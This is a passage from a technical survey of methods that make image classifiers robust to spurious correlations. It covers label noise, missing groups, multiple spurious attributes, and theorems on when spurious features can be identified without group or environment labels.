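| Bias-conflicting, wrong label | 2 | 0 | 2 |

Only a third of the error set consists of correctly labelled bias-conflicting images. Half of the total weight goes to mislabelled images, and among bias-aligned images, wrong labels outweigh right ones by two to one. The final classifier can therefore reduce its loss by predicting the opposite of what the attribute suggests. With a noise rate $\eta$ and an upweighting factor $\lambda_{\text{up}}$, this reversal happens when

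$$\lambda_{\text{up}} > \frac{1-\eta}{\eta}.$$

The threshold is 49 at 2% noise, 9 at 10% and 2.3 at 30%.

A committee would not solve the problem of wrong labels. It averages out the chance errors of individual models, but every member is given the same wrong label. If all 40 members of LWBC classify a mislabelled landbird as a landbird, the image gets the maximum weight of 50, compared with 0.98 for a correctly labelled landbird that they all classify correctly.

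In *Improving group robustness under noisy labels using predictive uncertainty*, Oh and colleagues (2022) tested JTT and LfF after randomly flipping some training labels. *Optimal Transport Reweighting for Robust Learning under Spurious Correlations and Label Noise* reports similar tests of Group DRO. The first four rows of the table come from the first paper and the last three from the second. END, KNN-RAD and POTER are methods designed for noisy labels.

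| Worst-group accuracy by noise rate | Waterbirds, 0% | 10% | 30% | CelebA, 0% | 10% | 30% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ERM | 68.7% | 64.8% | 62.9% | 48.7% | 47.7% | 48.5% |
| LfF | 71.0% | 71.0% | 66.0% | 78.8% | 8.0% | 5.2% |
| JTT | 84.6% | 56.5% | 2.7% | 82.2% | 74.8% | 15.1% |
| END | 82.8% | 84.2% | 81.8% | 82.6% | 79.7% | 77.8% |
| Group DRO | 90.6% | 72.9% | 52.2% | 89.3% | 66.9% | 54.8% |
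| KNN-RAD | 91.0% | 82.4% | 68.9% | 83.9% | 80.0% | 70.2% |
| POTER | 90.9% | 89.4% | 85.3% | 90.4% | 87.6% | 78.2% |

With 10% noise, JTT did worse than ERM on Waterbirds. With 30% noise, its average accuracy was 10.7%, far below guessing. This fits the reversal in the worked example, since a classifier that always predicts the opposite of what the background suggests would get about 5% of images right. LfF collapsed on CelebA but not on Waterbirds, where it had barely improved on ERM.

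Group DRO also lost most of its advantage. A wrong class label can put an image in the wrong group. If the groups use the recorded labels, 10% label noise moves about 350 landbirds on land into the "waterbirds on land" group, which has only about 50 real waterbirds left. Group DRO then puts its extra weight mostly on mislabelled landbirds.

Real measurement errors can have a similar effect. Oh and colleagues also predicted how strongly drugs bind to proteins, using laboratory data that were noisy because measurement conditions varied. Oversampling the examples with the highest loss raised the worst-group squared error from 0.86 to 1.20 on one of their two datasets.

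### Selecting examples without relying on the loss

END keeps JTT's two stages but selects examples by the auxiliary model's uncertainty instead of its mistakes. Oh and colleagues measure this uncertainty by entropy,

$$H(x) = -\sum_k p_k \log p_k,$$

where $p_k$ is the predicted probability of class $k$. With two classes, the entropy is 0.69 for an even split and 0.06 for probabilities of 0.99 and 0.01. If a model confidently recognizes a landbird on land, the entropy is low even when the recorded label says "waterbird". A waterbird on land gives the model conflicting evidence, so the entropy is higher. For a simplified linear model, Oh and colleagues prove that mislabelled examples are overrepresented among those with high loss but not among those with high entropy.

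END works only if its auxiliary model neither memorizes wrong labels nor becomes overconfident. It therefore trains that model with the loss $2 - 2p$, where $p$ is the probability of the recorded label. This is twice the GCE loss with $q = 1$, and it gives little influence to examples the model confidently misclassifies. Another term discourages overconfidence, and END averages the model's predictions from several points in training. It then oversamples the examples whose predictions have unusually high entropy and trains the final classifier by ERM.

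END needs an auxiliary model that has learned something about the birds as well as the background. A model that relied only on the background could give equally confident predictions for a waterbird on land and a landbird on land. LfF, in contrast, is designed to make its auxiliary model rely on the spurious attribute as much as possible.

Another option is to correct the labels first, and *Label Noise Robustness for Domain-Agnostic Fair Corrections via Nearest Neighbors Label Spreading* (2024) proposes doing so with the labels of similar examples. KNN-RAD, which also corrects labels by nearest neighbours, was more robust than Group DRO when the noise affected all groups equally. When only the bias-conflicting groups of Waterbirds had noisy labels, KNN-RAD's worst-group accuracy fell from 88.1% at 10% noise to 7.5% at 60%. At 60% noise, most neighbours of a waterbird on land also have the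 wrong label, so the correction spreads the errors.

POTER instead compares the training set with a small validation set that has correct class and group labels. It works in three steps:

1. Build a reference set from the validation images, with most of the weight on bias-conflicting groups.
2. Within each class, find the cheapest way to redistribute the weight of the training images so that it matches the reference set. Moving weight between two images costs more the further apart their features are.
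3. Compute a score $f_i$ for each training image, which measures how much the total cost would rise if that image had more weight. Then train once by ERM with weights proportional to $\exp(-f_i/\tau)$, where $\tau$ controls how uneven the weights are.

POTER compares a landbird labelled "waterbird" with real waterbirds on land, and gives it a low weight because its features are usually far from theirs. POTER still reached 78.3% on Waterbirds with 60% noise in the bias-conflicting groups. However, it uses group labels to choose the weights, whereas JTT uses them only for tuning.

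### Missing groups

Reweighting cannot help a group with no training examples, because there are no examples to upweight. This limit applies to the robot-arm photographs that Tsirigotis and colleagues use from the MPI3D dataset. The fewer of the six colours each shape appears in during training, the more test images show a shape in a new colour.

| Unbiased accuracy by colours seen per shape | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 |
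|---|---|---|---|---|
| Share of test images with a familiar combination | 33.3% | 50.0% | 66.7% | 83.3% |
| ERM | 31.9% | 47.7% | 71.9% | 83.1% |
| JTT | 31.9% | 48.9% | 67.8% | 83.3% |
| Group DRO | 31.2% | 46.0% | 69.7% | 82.2% |
| uLA | 59.6% | 80.5% | 91.1% | 98.1% |

ERM, JTT and Group DRO have accuracies close to the share of examples with familiar combinations, which suggests that they classify those examples correctly and almost all others incorrectly.

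If uLA gets every familiar combination right, it gets about 39% of the unfamiliar ones right with two colours per shape and 88% with five. Tsirigotis and colleagues also tested uLA with the true colours instead of inferred ones, and found a large gap between the two versions. Attribute labels can therefore still matter when a group is missing, but only if the method uses them for something other than reweighting, such as adjusting the class scores as uLA does.

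A nearly empty group causes a similar problem. In *Peel, Don't Whack*, Alavi (2026) added four spurious attributes, such as a tint and a border, to photographs of cats and dogs, each agreeing with the label 95% of the time. Among 8,000 training images, the expected number that conflict with all four is only 0.05. Worst-group accuracy was 0.0% for ERM, 0.2% for JTT, 34.4% for Group DRO and 43.6% for last-layer retraining with group labels. Training on images with all four attributes randomized gave 70.9%, close to the roughly 73% achievable from the animals alone.

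One remedy is to create the missing examples. *BiasEdit* (Seo, Park and colleagues, 2026) uses a vision-language model to list keywords for each training image. From the keywords that make each class more likely, it then chooses the one that carries the most information about that class. An image-editing model changes either that attribute or the class itself, for example by turning a young woman into a young man or an old woman. The paper reports that this works even when every training image is bias-aligned.

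Alavi's generated edits raised worst-group accuracy on Waterbirds from 74.1% to 80.0%, compared with 94.0% for exact background swaps, but did not improve on ERM on CelebA. Only 14% to 43% of the accepted edits changed the background. Editing can also introduce label noise if it alters the object but keeps the label. In a version of Waterbirds with added watermarks, Alavi randomized the backgrounds and deliberately replaced the bird in 5% of images without changing the label. Worst-group accuracy fell from 93.4% to 63.4%.

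### Several spurious attributes

Li, Evtimov and colleagues (2022) created the UrbanCars dataset in *A Whac-A-Mole Dilemma* to test what happens when training data contain two spurious attributes. The background and a second object each match the type of car (urban, such as sedans, or country, such as trucks) in 95% of training images. Both match in 90.25% of images and neither matches in 0.25%.

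The table shows how far accuracy falls below its average when one or both attributes conflict with the label. JTT and EIIL appear twice because their results depend on how long their auxiliary models train.

| Method | Average accuracy | Drop: background conflicts | Drop: object conflicts | Drop: both conflict |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ERM | 97.6% | 15.3 | 11.2 | 69.2 |
| LfF | 97.2% | 11.6 | 18.4 | 63.2 |
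| JTT, 1 epoch | 95.9% | 8.1 | 13.3 | 40.1 |
| JTT, 2 epochs | 94.6% | 23.3 | 5.3 | 52.1 |
| EIIL, 1 epoch | 95.5% | 4.2 | 24.7 | 44.9 |
| EIIL, 2 epochs | 95.5% | 21.5 | 6.8 | 49.6 |
| Group DRO, background labels only | 96.0% | 4.2 | 26.9 | 56.5 |
| Group DRO, object labels only | 95.7% | 31.4 | 0.5 | 54.9 |
| Group DRO, both labels | 91.6% | 10.9 | 3.6 | 16.4 |

LfF, JTT and EIIL each reduced the drop for one attribute and increased it for the other. One more epoch changed which attribute JTT and EIIL corrected. Li, Evtimov and colleagues explain this by the order in which ERM learns the attributes. After one epoch, 82.6% of its predictions matched the background and 60.6% matched the object. After two, both shares were about 71%. Its mistakes after one epoch are therefore mostly on examples where the background conflicts with the label, while its mistakes after two include more examples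 where the object does.

Group DRO had the same problem when it used labels for only one attribute. With labels for both, it reduced all three drops. Group labels thus solve this problem only if someone has identified every important attribute.

All of these methods still improved accuracy when both attributes conflicted with the label. Alavi's theory for linear classifiers explains how this can happen while another group gets worse. Let $s_c$ be the strength of the real features and $s_j$ that of spurious attribute $j$. The classifier is right about a group if

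$$s_c + \sum_{j\ \text{agrees}} s_j - \sum_{j\ \text{conflicts}} s_j > 0.$$

Randomizing an attribute during training removes it from both sums. The table uses invented strengths of 2 for the car, 3 for the background and 2.5 for the object.

| Group | Sum before | Sum after removing the background |
|---|---|---|
| Both agree | 7.5 | 4.5 |
| Only background conflicts | 1.5 | 4.5 |
| Only object conflicts | 2.5 | −0.5 |
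| Both conflict | −3.5 | −0.5 |

Before the correction, the background helped the classifier when the object was misleading, so removing it makes the classifier fail on the third group, although the lowest sum rises from −3.5 to −0.5. Alavi proves that in this model, removing more attributes never lowers worst-group accuracy. The classifier is right about every group once $s_c$ exceeds the combined strength of the remaining attributes, so the weakest ones don't have to be removed.

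The Waterbirds version with watermarks showed the same pattern. Randomizing the background lowered accuracy from 97.3% to 93.5% on images where only the watermark conflicted with the label, but raised worst-group accuracy from 66.5% to 93.4%. Randomizing both attributes raised it to 98.2%. Worst-group accuracy can improve while accuracy on other groups falls, which is a reason to report every group separately.

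The problem also occurs in ordinary photographs. Li, Evtimov and colleagues found that many pictures of cartons in ImageNet have a watermark, and that adding one to test images lowered a standard network's accuracy from 76.1% to 49.4%. When they retrained its last layer with JTT, it relied more on both watermarks and backgrounds, though the increases were all below 10%, much smaller than on UrbanCars.

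Their remedy, Last Layer Ensemble, trains a separate last layer for each kind of altered image, such as those with swapped backgrounds. Another small classifier estimates which alteration a test image resembles and weights the layers accordingly. On UrbanCars, the ensemble reduced the three drops to 2.1, 2.7 and 5.9 points. The method needs no group labels on the training images, but someone has to know which attributes to alter.

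### Late-learned attributes, more classes and more groups

Joshi and colleagues made two versions of SpuCoSun, a dataset with four classes and 16 groups. In both, networks learn the spurious attribute before the real features, but they learn it more slowly in one version.

| SpuCoSun | Worst group, fast | Worst group, slow | Average, fast | Average, slow |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ERM | 21.9% | 29.3% | 96.7% | 96.0% |
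| JTT | 63.5% | 55.8% | 85.1% | 88.8% |
| SPARE | 66.3% | 62.2% | 79.1% | 80.3% |
| EIIL | 64.4% | 65.9% | 79.0% | 76.1% |
| Group balancing | 64.4% | 69.9% | 78.1% | 79.1% |

JTT's worst-group accuracy was almost eight points lower on the slow version, and SPARE's was four points lower. Group balancing, which uses true group labels, did better on the slow version, so the attribute itself was not harder to correct for. Joshi and colleagues conclude that late-learned attributes are harder for methods that infer groups. EIIL was an exception, with slightly higher worst-group accuracy on the slow version and a smaller gap between its worst-group and average accuracy.

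Having more groups made it harder for all methods, including those with group labels, to close the gap between worst-group and average accuracy. Having more classes but the same number of groups made it harder for them to improve the worst group without lowering the average. On the slow version of SpuCoSun, group balancing raised worst-group accuracy by 41 points but lowered average accuracy by 17.

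The highest worst-group accuracy was 14 points lower on SpuCoAnimals than on UrbanCars. Both datasets have eight groups, but SpuCoAnimals has four classes instead of two. The images also differ, so the number of classes may not explain the whole gap.

### Other kinds of shift

A classifier can fail on a group even if no spurious attribute misleads it. Yang and colleagues separate the possible causes by writing the probability of label $y$ as a product:

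$$P(y \mid x) = \frac{P(x_{\text{core}} \mid y)}{P(x_{\text{core}})} \cdot \frac{P(a \mid y, x_{\text{core}})}{P(a \mid x_{\text{core}})} \cdot P(y).$$

The first factor depends on the real features $x_{\text{core}}$, the second on the attribute $a$, and the third on how common the class is. A spurious correlation distorts the second factor, and class imbalance distorts the third. Attribute imbalance, where some attribute values are much rarer than others, also affects the second factor. In the fourth case, which Yang and colleagues call attribute generalization, some attribute values never occur in training, so the data provide no estimate of the second factor for those values.

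In SubpopBench, gains over ERM were consistent only for spurious correlations and class imbalance, not for unseen attributes. Reweighting can only correct the balance between examples in the training set, and examples with an unseen attribute are missing from it, as in the MPI3D test. Three SubpopBench datasets have this problem: ImageNetBG, NICO++ and Living17.

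## Can spurious features be identified without extra information?

Spurious features cannot, in general, be identified without extra information. A method without group labels has to select which of several predictive features to treat as spurious, and the same inputs and labels can arise in situations that require opposite choices. Lin, Tan and colleagues (2022) proved this in *ZIN* for data pooled from several environments, which are sources or periods that differ in how strongly a spurious feature is associated with the label. A feature is stable (they call it "invariant") if its relation to the label is the same in every environment.

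### Two worlds with the same data

The example has a label and two features, each of which is 0 or 1. The data points come equally from two environments, but the dataset does not record which environment each one came from.

In the first world, the first feature is stable and agrees with the label 75% of the time. The second feature is spurious and agrees with the label 80% of the time in environment A and 90% in environment B. In the second world, the second feature is stable and agrees 85% of the time, while the first is spurious and agrees 80% of the time in environment A and 70% in environment B.

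Within each environment, the two features agree or disagree with the label independently, so the probabilities multiply. In the first world, for example, the probability that both features agree with the label is 0.75 × 0.80 = 0.600 in A and 0.75 × 0.90 = 0.675 in B, which averages to 0.6375.

| Features that agree with the label | World 1, A | World 1, B | World 2, A | World 2, B | Pooled, either world |
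|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Both | 0.600 | 0.675 | 0.680 | 0.595 | 0.6375 |
| Only the first | 0.150 | 0.075 | 0.120 | 0.105 | 0.1125 |
| Only the second | 0.200 | 0.225 | 0.170 | 0.255 | 0.2125 |
| Neither | 0.050 | 0.025 | 0.030 | 0.045 | 0.0375 |

The pooled data are the same in both worlds, so collecting more data or training a larger network cannot distinguish them. An algorithm that chooses the first feature is right in only one of the two worlds. Environment labels would identify the stable feature, because only that feature agrees with the class label equally often in environments A and B.

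### The general theorem

Lin and colleagues consider a broad class of data in which the stable features and some independent noise determine the label, the input is a one-to-one function of the stable and spurious features together, and nobody recorded the environments. They prove that for any such data, another process produces the same pooled distribution, but with a stable feature that was spurious in the original process.

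The proof swaps the features' roles. If $x_v$ is the stable feature and $x_s$ the spurious one, the chain rule of probability gives

$$P(x_s)\,P(y \mid x_s)\,P(x_v \mid y, x_s) = P(x_v, x_s, y).$$

One can therefore produce the same data by generating the spurious feature first, then the label from it, and then the stable feature. On Waterbirds, this would mean that the background determines the label and the bird's appearance is only correlated with it. People reject this interpretation because they know what a waterbird is, but the images and labels don't contain that knowledge.

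The theorem shows that no algorithm can identify the stable features for every possible process from inputs and labels alone. An algorithm can still succeed on a particular dataset if the features it inherently favors happen to be the stable ones. The theorem does not cover methods tuned with group labels, such as JTT in its usual form, because those labels reveal which attribute is spurious.

### The same methods in both worlds

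Lin and colleagues built both worlds from handwritten digits in two classes, with shape as the first feature and colour as the second. In the test data, the spurious feature agrees with the label only 10% of the time. A classifier that follows shape should therefore score about 75% in the world where shape is stable and 10% in the world where colour is stable. A classifier that follows colour should score about 10% in the first world and 85% in the second.

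They compared ERM, LfF and EIIL with IRM, which seeks a single classifier that is optimal in every environment. Only IRM received the true environments.

| Test accuracy | Shape is stable | Colour is stable | Mean |
|---|---|---|---|
| ERM | 14.5% | 80.1% | 47.3% |
| LfF | 21.2% | 74.2% | 47.7% |
| EIIL | 67.2% | 17.8% | 42.5% |
| IRM, with true environments | 66.4% | 84.7% | 75.6% |

On average across the two worlds, every method without environment labels did worse than guessing. Their training accuracies did not reveal this. EIIL's training accuracy was 72.5% in one world and 74.0% in the other, and LfF's was 76.7% and 76.6%.

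EIIL's reference model probably relied on colour in both worlds, because colour is easier to learn than shape and agrees with the label more often. The second stage therefore learned to ignore colour, which is correct only in the first world.

Where shape is stable, colour is both spurious and easy to learn, as LfF assumes, so the theorem does not explain LfF's low score there. But 15% of these images are bias-conflicting, and Vandenhirtz and colleagues had found that LfF did worse than ERM when 10% or 20% of images were bias-conflicting. A quarter of the labels also disagree with the digit's shape, which has the same effect as label noise.

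Pezeshki and colleagues tested XRM on the same pair of worlds and on a second pair in which shape agrees with the label 85% of the time and colour 75%.

| Test accuracy | Shape stable, 75% | Shape stable, 85% | Colour stable, 75% | Colour stable, 85% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ERM | 37% | 67% | 75% | 85% |
| XRM with Group DRO | 71% | 82% | 40% | 57% |

XRM beat ERM whenever shape was the stable feature and lost to it whenever colour was. However, the runs may have differed in more than which feature was stable. ERM's 85% in the last column suggests that it followed colour, but then it should have scored about 10% in the first column, where it scored 37%.

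Pezeshki and colleagues accept the impossibility result. They recommend XRM for problems where the user wants the classifier to ignore whatever feature it learns fastest. The user therefore has to supply the missing information by deciding that their problem is of this kind.

### What the methods assume instead

Each family of label-free methods escapes the theorem by assuming something about the spurious feature.

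| Methods | Assumption | When it fails |
|---|---|---|
| LfF, JTT, EIIL, XRM | The first model relies mainly on the spurious feature, usually because it learns that feature first | The stable feature is easier to learn |
| uLA | A linear classifier on features learned without class labels relies on the spurious feature | The stable feature is the more prominent one in those features |
| GEORGE and other clustering methods | Groups form separate clusters within each class | Examples differ more in other ways, such as pose or handwriting |
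| LWBC | Models trained on small random subsets remain biased | The subsets teach the stable feature, or hardly anything |

The theorem applies to a committee however many members it has. A random subset of the pooled data has the same expected proportions in both worlds, so each of LWBC's 40 members would tend to make the same mistakes in both.

*Reproducibility study on how to find Spurious Correlations, Shortcut Learning, Clever Hans* tested group labels from SpRAy, which clusters maps of what influenced each prediction. The labels were reliable only when the spurious feature was simple and clearly separable, and their quality fell quickly as the feature became more complex.

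LaBonte and Muthukumar proved for one artificial problem that networks learn spurious features faster, yet they call this premise "tenuous". They say the same of the premise behind last-layer retraining, which is that a network has learned the right features and only weights them badly.

Chen, Bian and colleagues (2023), in *Does Invariant Graph Learning via Environment Augmentation Learn Invariance?*, looked for the weakest assumptions that would allow spurious features to be identified without extra information. They studied graphs, such as molecules, in which one part is stable and another spurious, and proved a similar impossibility result. They then assumed that the spurious part's relation to the label varies between environments, and that the two parts are never equally strongly associated with the label. They write that the second assumption resolves the counterexample of Lin and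 colleagues.

The assumption does not seem to be enough to identify spurious features. In the two-feature example, the second feature agrees with the label more often than the first in all four environments, so both worlds satisfy the assumption. The guarantee also requires that an auxiliary model's mistakes separate the graphs by their spurious parts, and that the size of the stable part is known. It probably depends largely on these two conditions.

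Their method beat ERM both when the stable part had the stronger link to the label (84.3% against 77.3%) and when it had the weaker one (72.5% against 42.7%). But none of the four datasets in this test was a copy of another with the roles swapped, so the test did not include the case covered by the impossibility theorem.

### How often the assumptions hold

These assumptions may often hold for real images, even though nothing guarantees them. Pezeshki and colleagues note that the feature a network learns fastest is often spurious. Group DRO reached a worst-group accuracy of 88.1% on Waterbirds and 89.1% on CelebA using groups inferred by XRM, with no group labels even for validation. With human group labels, it reached 86.5% and 88.3%.

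This is strong evidence that the assumption holds on those two datasets. Researchers use these benchmarks because ordinary networks rely on the spurious attribute, so the evidence is weaker for new data.

Pezeshki and colleagues also applied XRM to the original CIFAR-10 photographs, which have no group labels. It separated typical images of planes and deer, such as planes in blue skies and deer on green landscapes, from less typical ones. A person can see that background colour does not define a deer, but XRM only detected that the less typical images were harder to classify.

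EIIL had mixed results on other real data that Lin and colleagues tested. In one task, classifiers trained on other regions had to recognize types of land cover in Africa from satellite data. EIIL scored 64.8%, compared with 58.3% for ERM. In another, models trained on houses built up to 1950 had to predict the prices of newer ones. EIIL's mean squared error was 0.96, twice ERM's 0.48.

### When side information is enough

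Lin and colleagues' method, ZIN, uses an extra variable $Z$ recorded with each example, such as the time or place of a photograph. Using only $Z$, it learns the division of examples into environments that makes spurious features look as unstable as possible. It also trains a classifier that avoids unstable features.

Let $H(Y \mid \cdot)$ be the uncertainty about the label that remains when something else is known, and let $\rho(Z)$ be a division into environments based on $Z$. ZIN needs two conditions:

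$$H(Y \mid X_v, \rho(Z)) = H(Y \mid X_v) \quad \text{for every } \rho,$$

$$H(Y \mid X_s^k) - H(Y \mid X_s^k, \rho(Z)) \ge C > 0 \quad \text{for some } \rho, \text{ for each spurious feature } X_s^k.$$

The first condition means that $Z$ adds no information about the label once the stable features are known. The second means that every spurious feature's relation to the label changes under at least one division.

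Suppose that in the first world of the two-feature example, all images from environment A are older than those from B. If we divide the data by date, the first feature's agreement is 75% on both sides, so the uncertainty given that feature does not change. The second feature's agreement is 80% on one side and 90% on the other, which lowers the uncertainty from 0.610 to 0.595 bits. In the second world, the split lowers the uncertainty only for the first feature, from 0.811 to 0.802 bits. The date therefore distinguishes the two worlds, but the differences are so small that detecting them requires a good deal of data.

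Lin and colleagues prove that the two conditions are sufficient, given technical assumptions such as a flexible enough classifier and features that each add information of their own. If either condition fails, the method can drop a stable feature or keep a spurious one. The proofs cover choosing among observed features and learning linear combinations of them, but not the features of a deep network.

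EIIL violates the first condition because the way it divides the data can depend on the label. If it put every waterbird in one environment and every landbird in the other, the environment would reveal the label, and even the bird's shape would look unstable. Side information has the same problem if it directly affects the label or results from it. For example, knowing which hospital took an X-ray could help expose a classifier's reliance on the scanner, but not if hospitals also diagnose the disease by different criteria.

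On the land-cover task, ZIN scored 66.1% with location as side information and 62.5% with climate. Lin and colleagues say the score was lower with climate because climate contains some information about the land cover itself.

The side information also has to be rich enough. In a CelebA task, classifiers had to recognize smiles, and gender was the spurious attribute. ZIN had no gender labels but could use other annotations, such as age and eyeglasses. ZIN's accuracy in the worst test environment was 47.6% with one annotation, the same as ERM's, but 63.5% with four and 67.3% with seven. IRM reached 75.0% with environments based on gender.

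In *Provably Invariant Learning without Domain Information*, Tan, Lin and colleagues (2023) look for suitable side information within the input. Their method, TIVA, searches for features that are independent of the label but related to how the spurious features behave. Assuming faithfulness, which means that every causal connection shows up as a statistical dependence, such a feature cannot be an effect of the label, and Tan and colleagues prove that it satisfies ZIN's first condition. This does not contradict the impossibility theorem, because TIVA requires the input to contain such a feature. The two-feature example has none, since both features predict the label.

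Side information can be useful even if it identifies the environments imperfectly. *Active Learning of Robust Models* (2026) considers algorithms that choose which unlabelled examples to label. Stable and spurious features are equally useful for modelling the inputs, so the inputs alone cannot guide that choice. The paper adds a source label that is only noisily related to the environment.

Even knowing the true environments may not be enough to identify a spurious feature if the environments are too similar. Lin and colleagues simulated data in which a spurious feature agreed with the label 99.9% of the time in one period and less often in another. When agreement in the second period was 70%, accuracy in the worst test environment was 85.4% for ZIN and 85.5% for IRM. When it was 90%, both accuracies fell to about 76%, although IRM still had the true environments.

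Zhou, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Is Spurious Correlation Removal Always Learnable?*, analysed a simplified model with normally distributed features. If the relation between spurious and stable features is the same in every environment, even unlimited data may not identify the stable features. If the relation differs, the amount of data needed grows with the inverse square of the difference, so halving the difference requires four times as many examples. A few very different environments can therefore be more useful than many similar ones.

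They also constructed problems where the data contain enough information to identify the stable feature, but finding it may take too long. An exhaustive search would succeed with a moderate number of examples, but any fast algorithm that succeeded would also solve another problem that they assume is hard. This is a worst-case result that depends on that assumption, so it does not imply that ordinary image datasets are this difficult.
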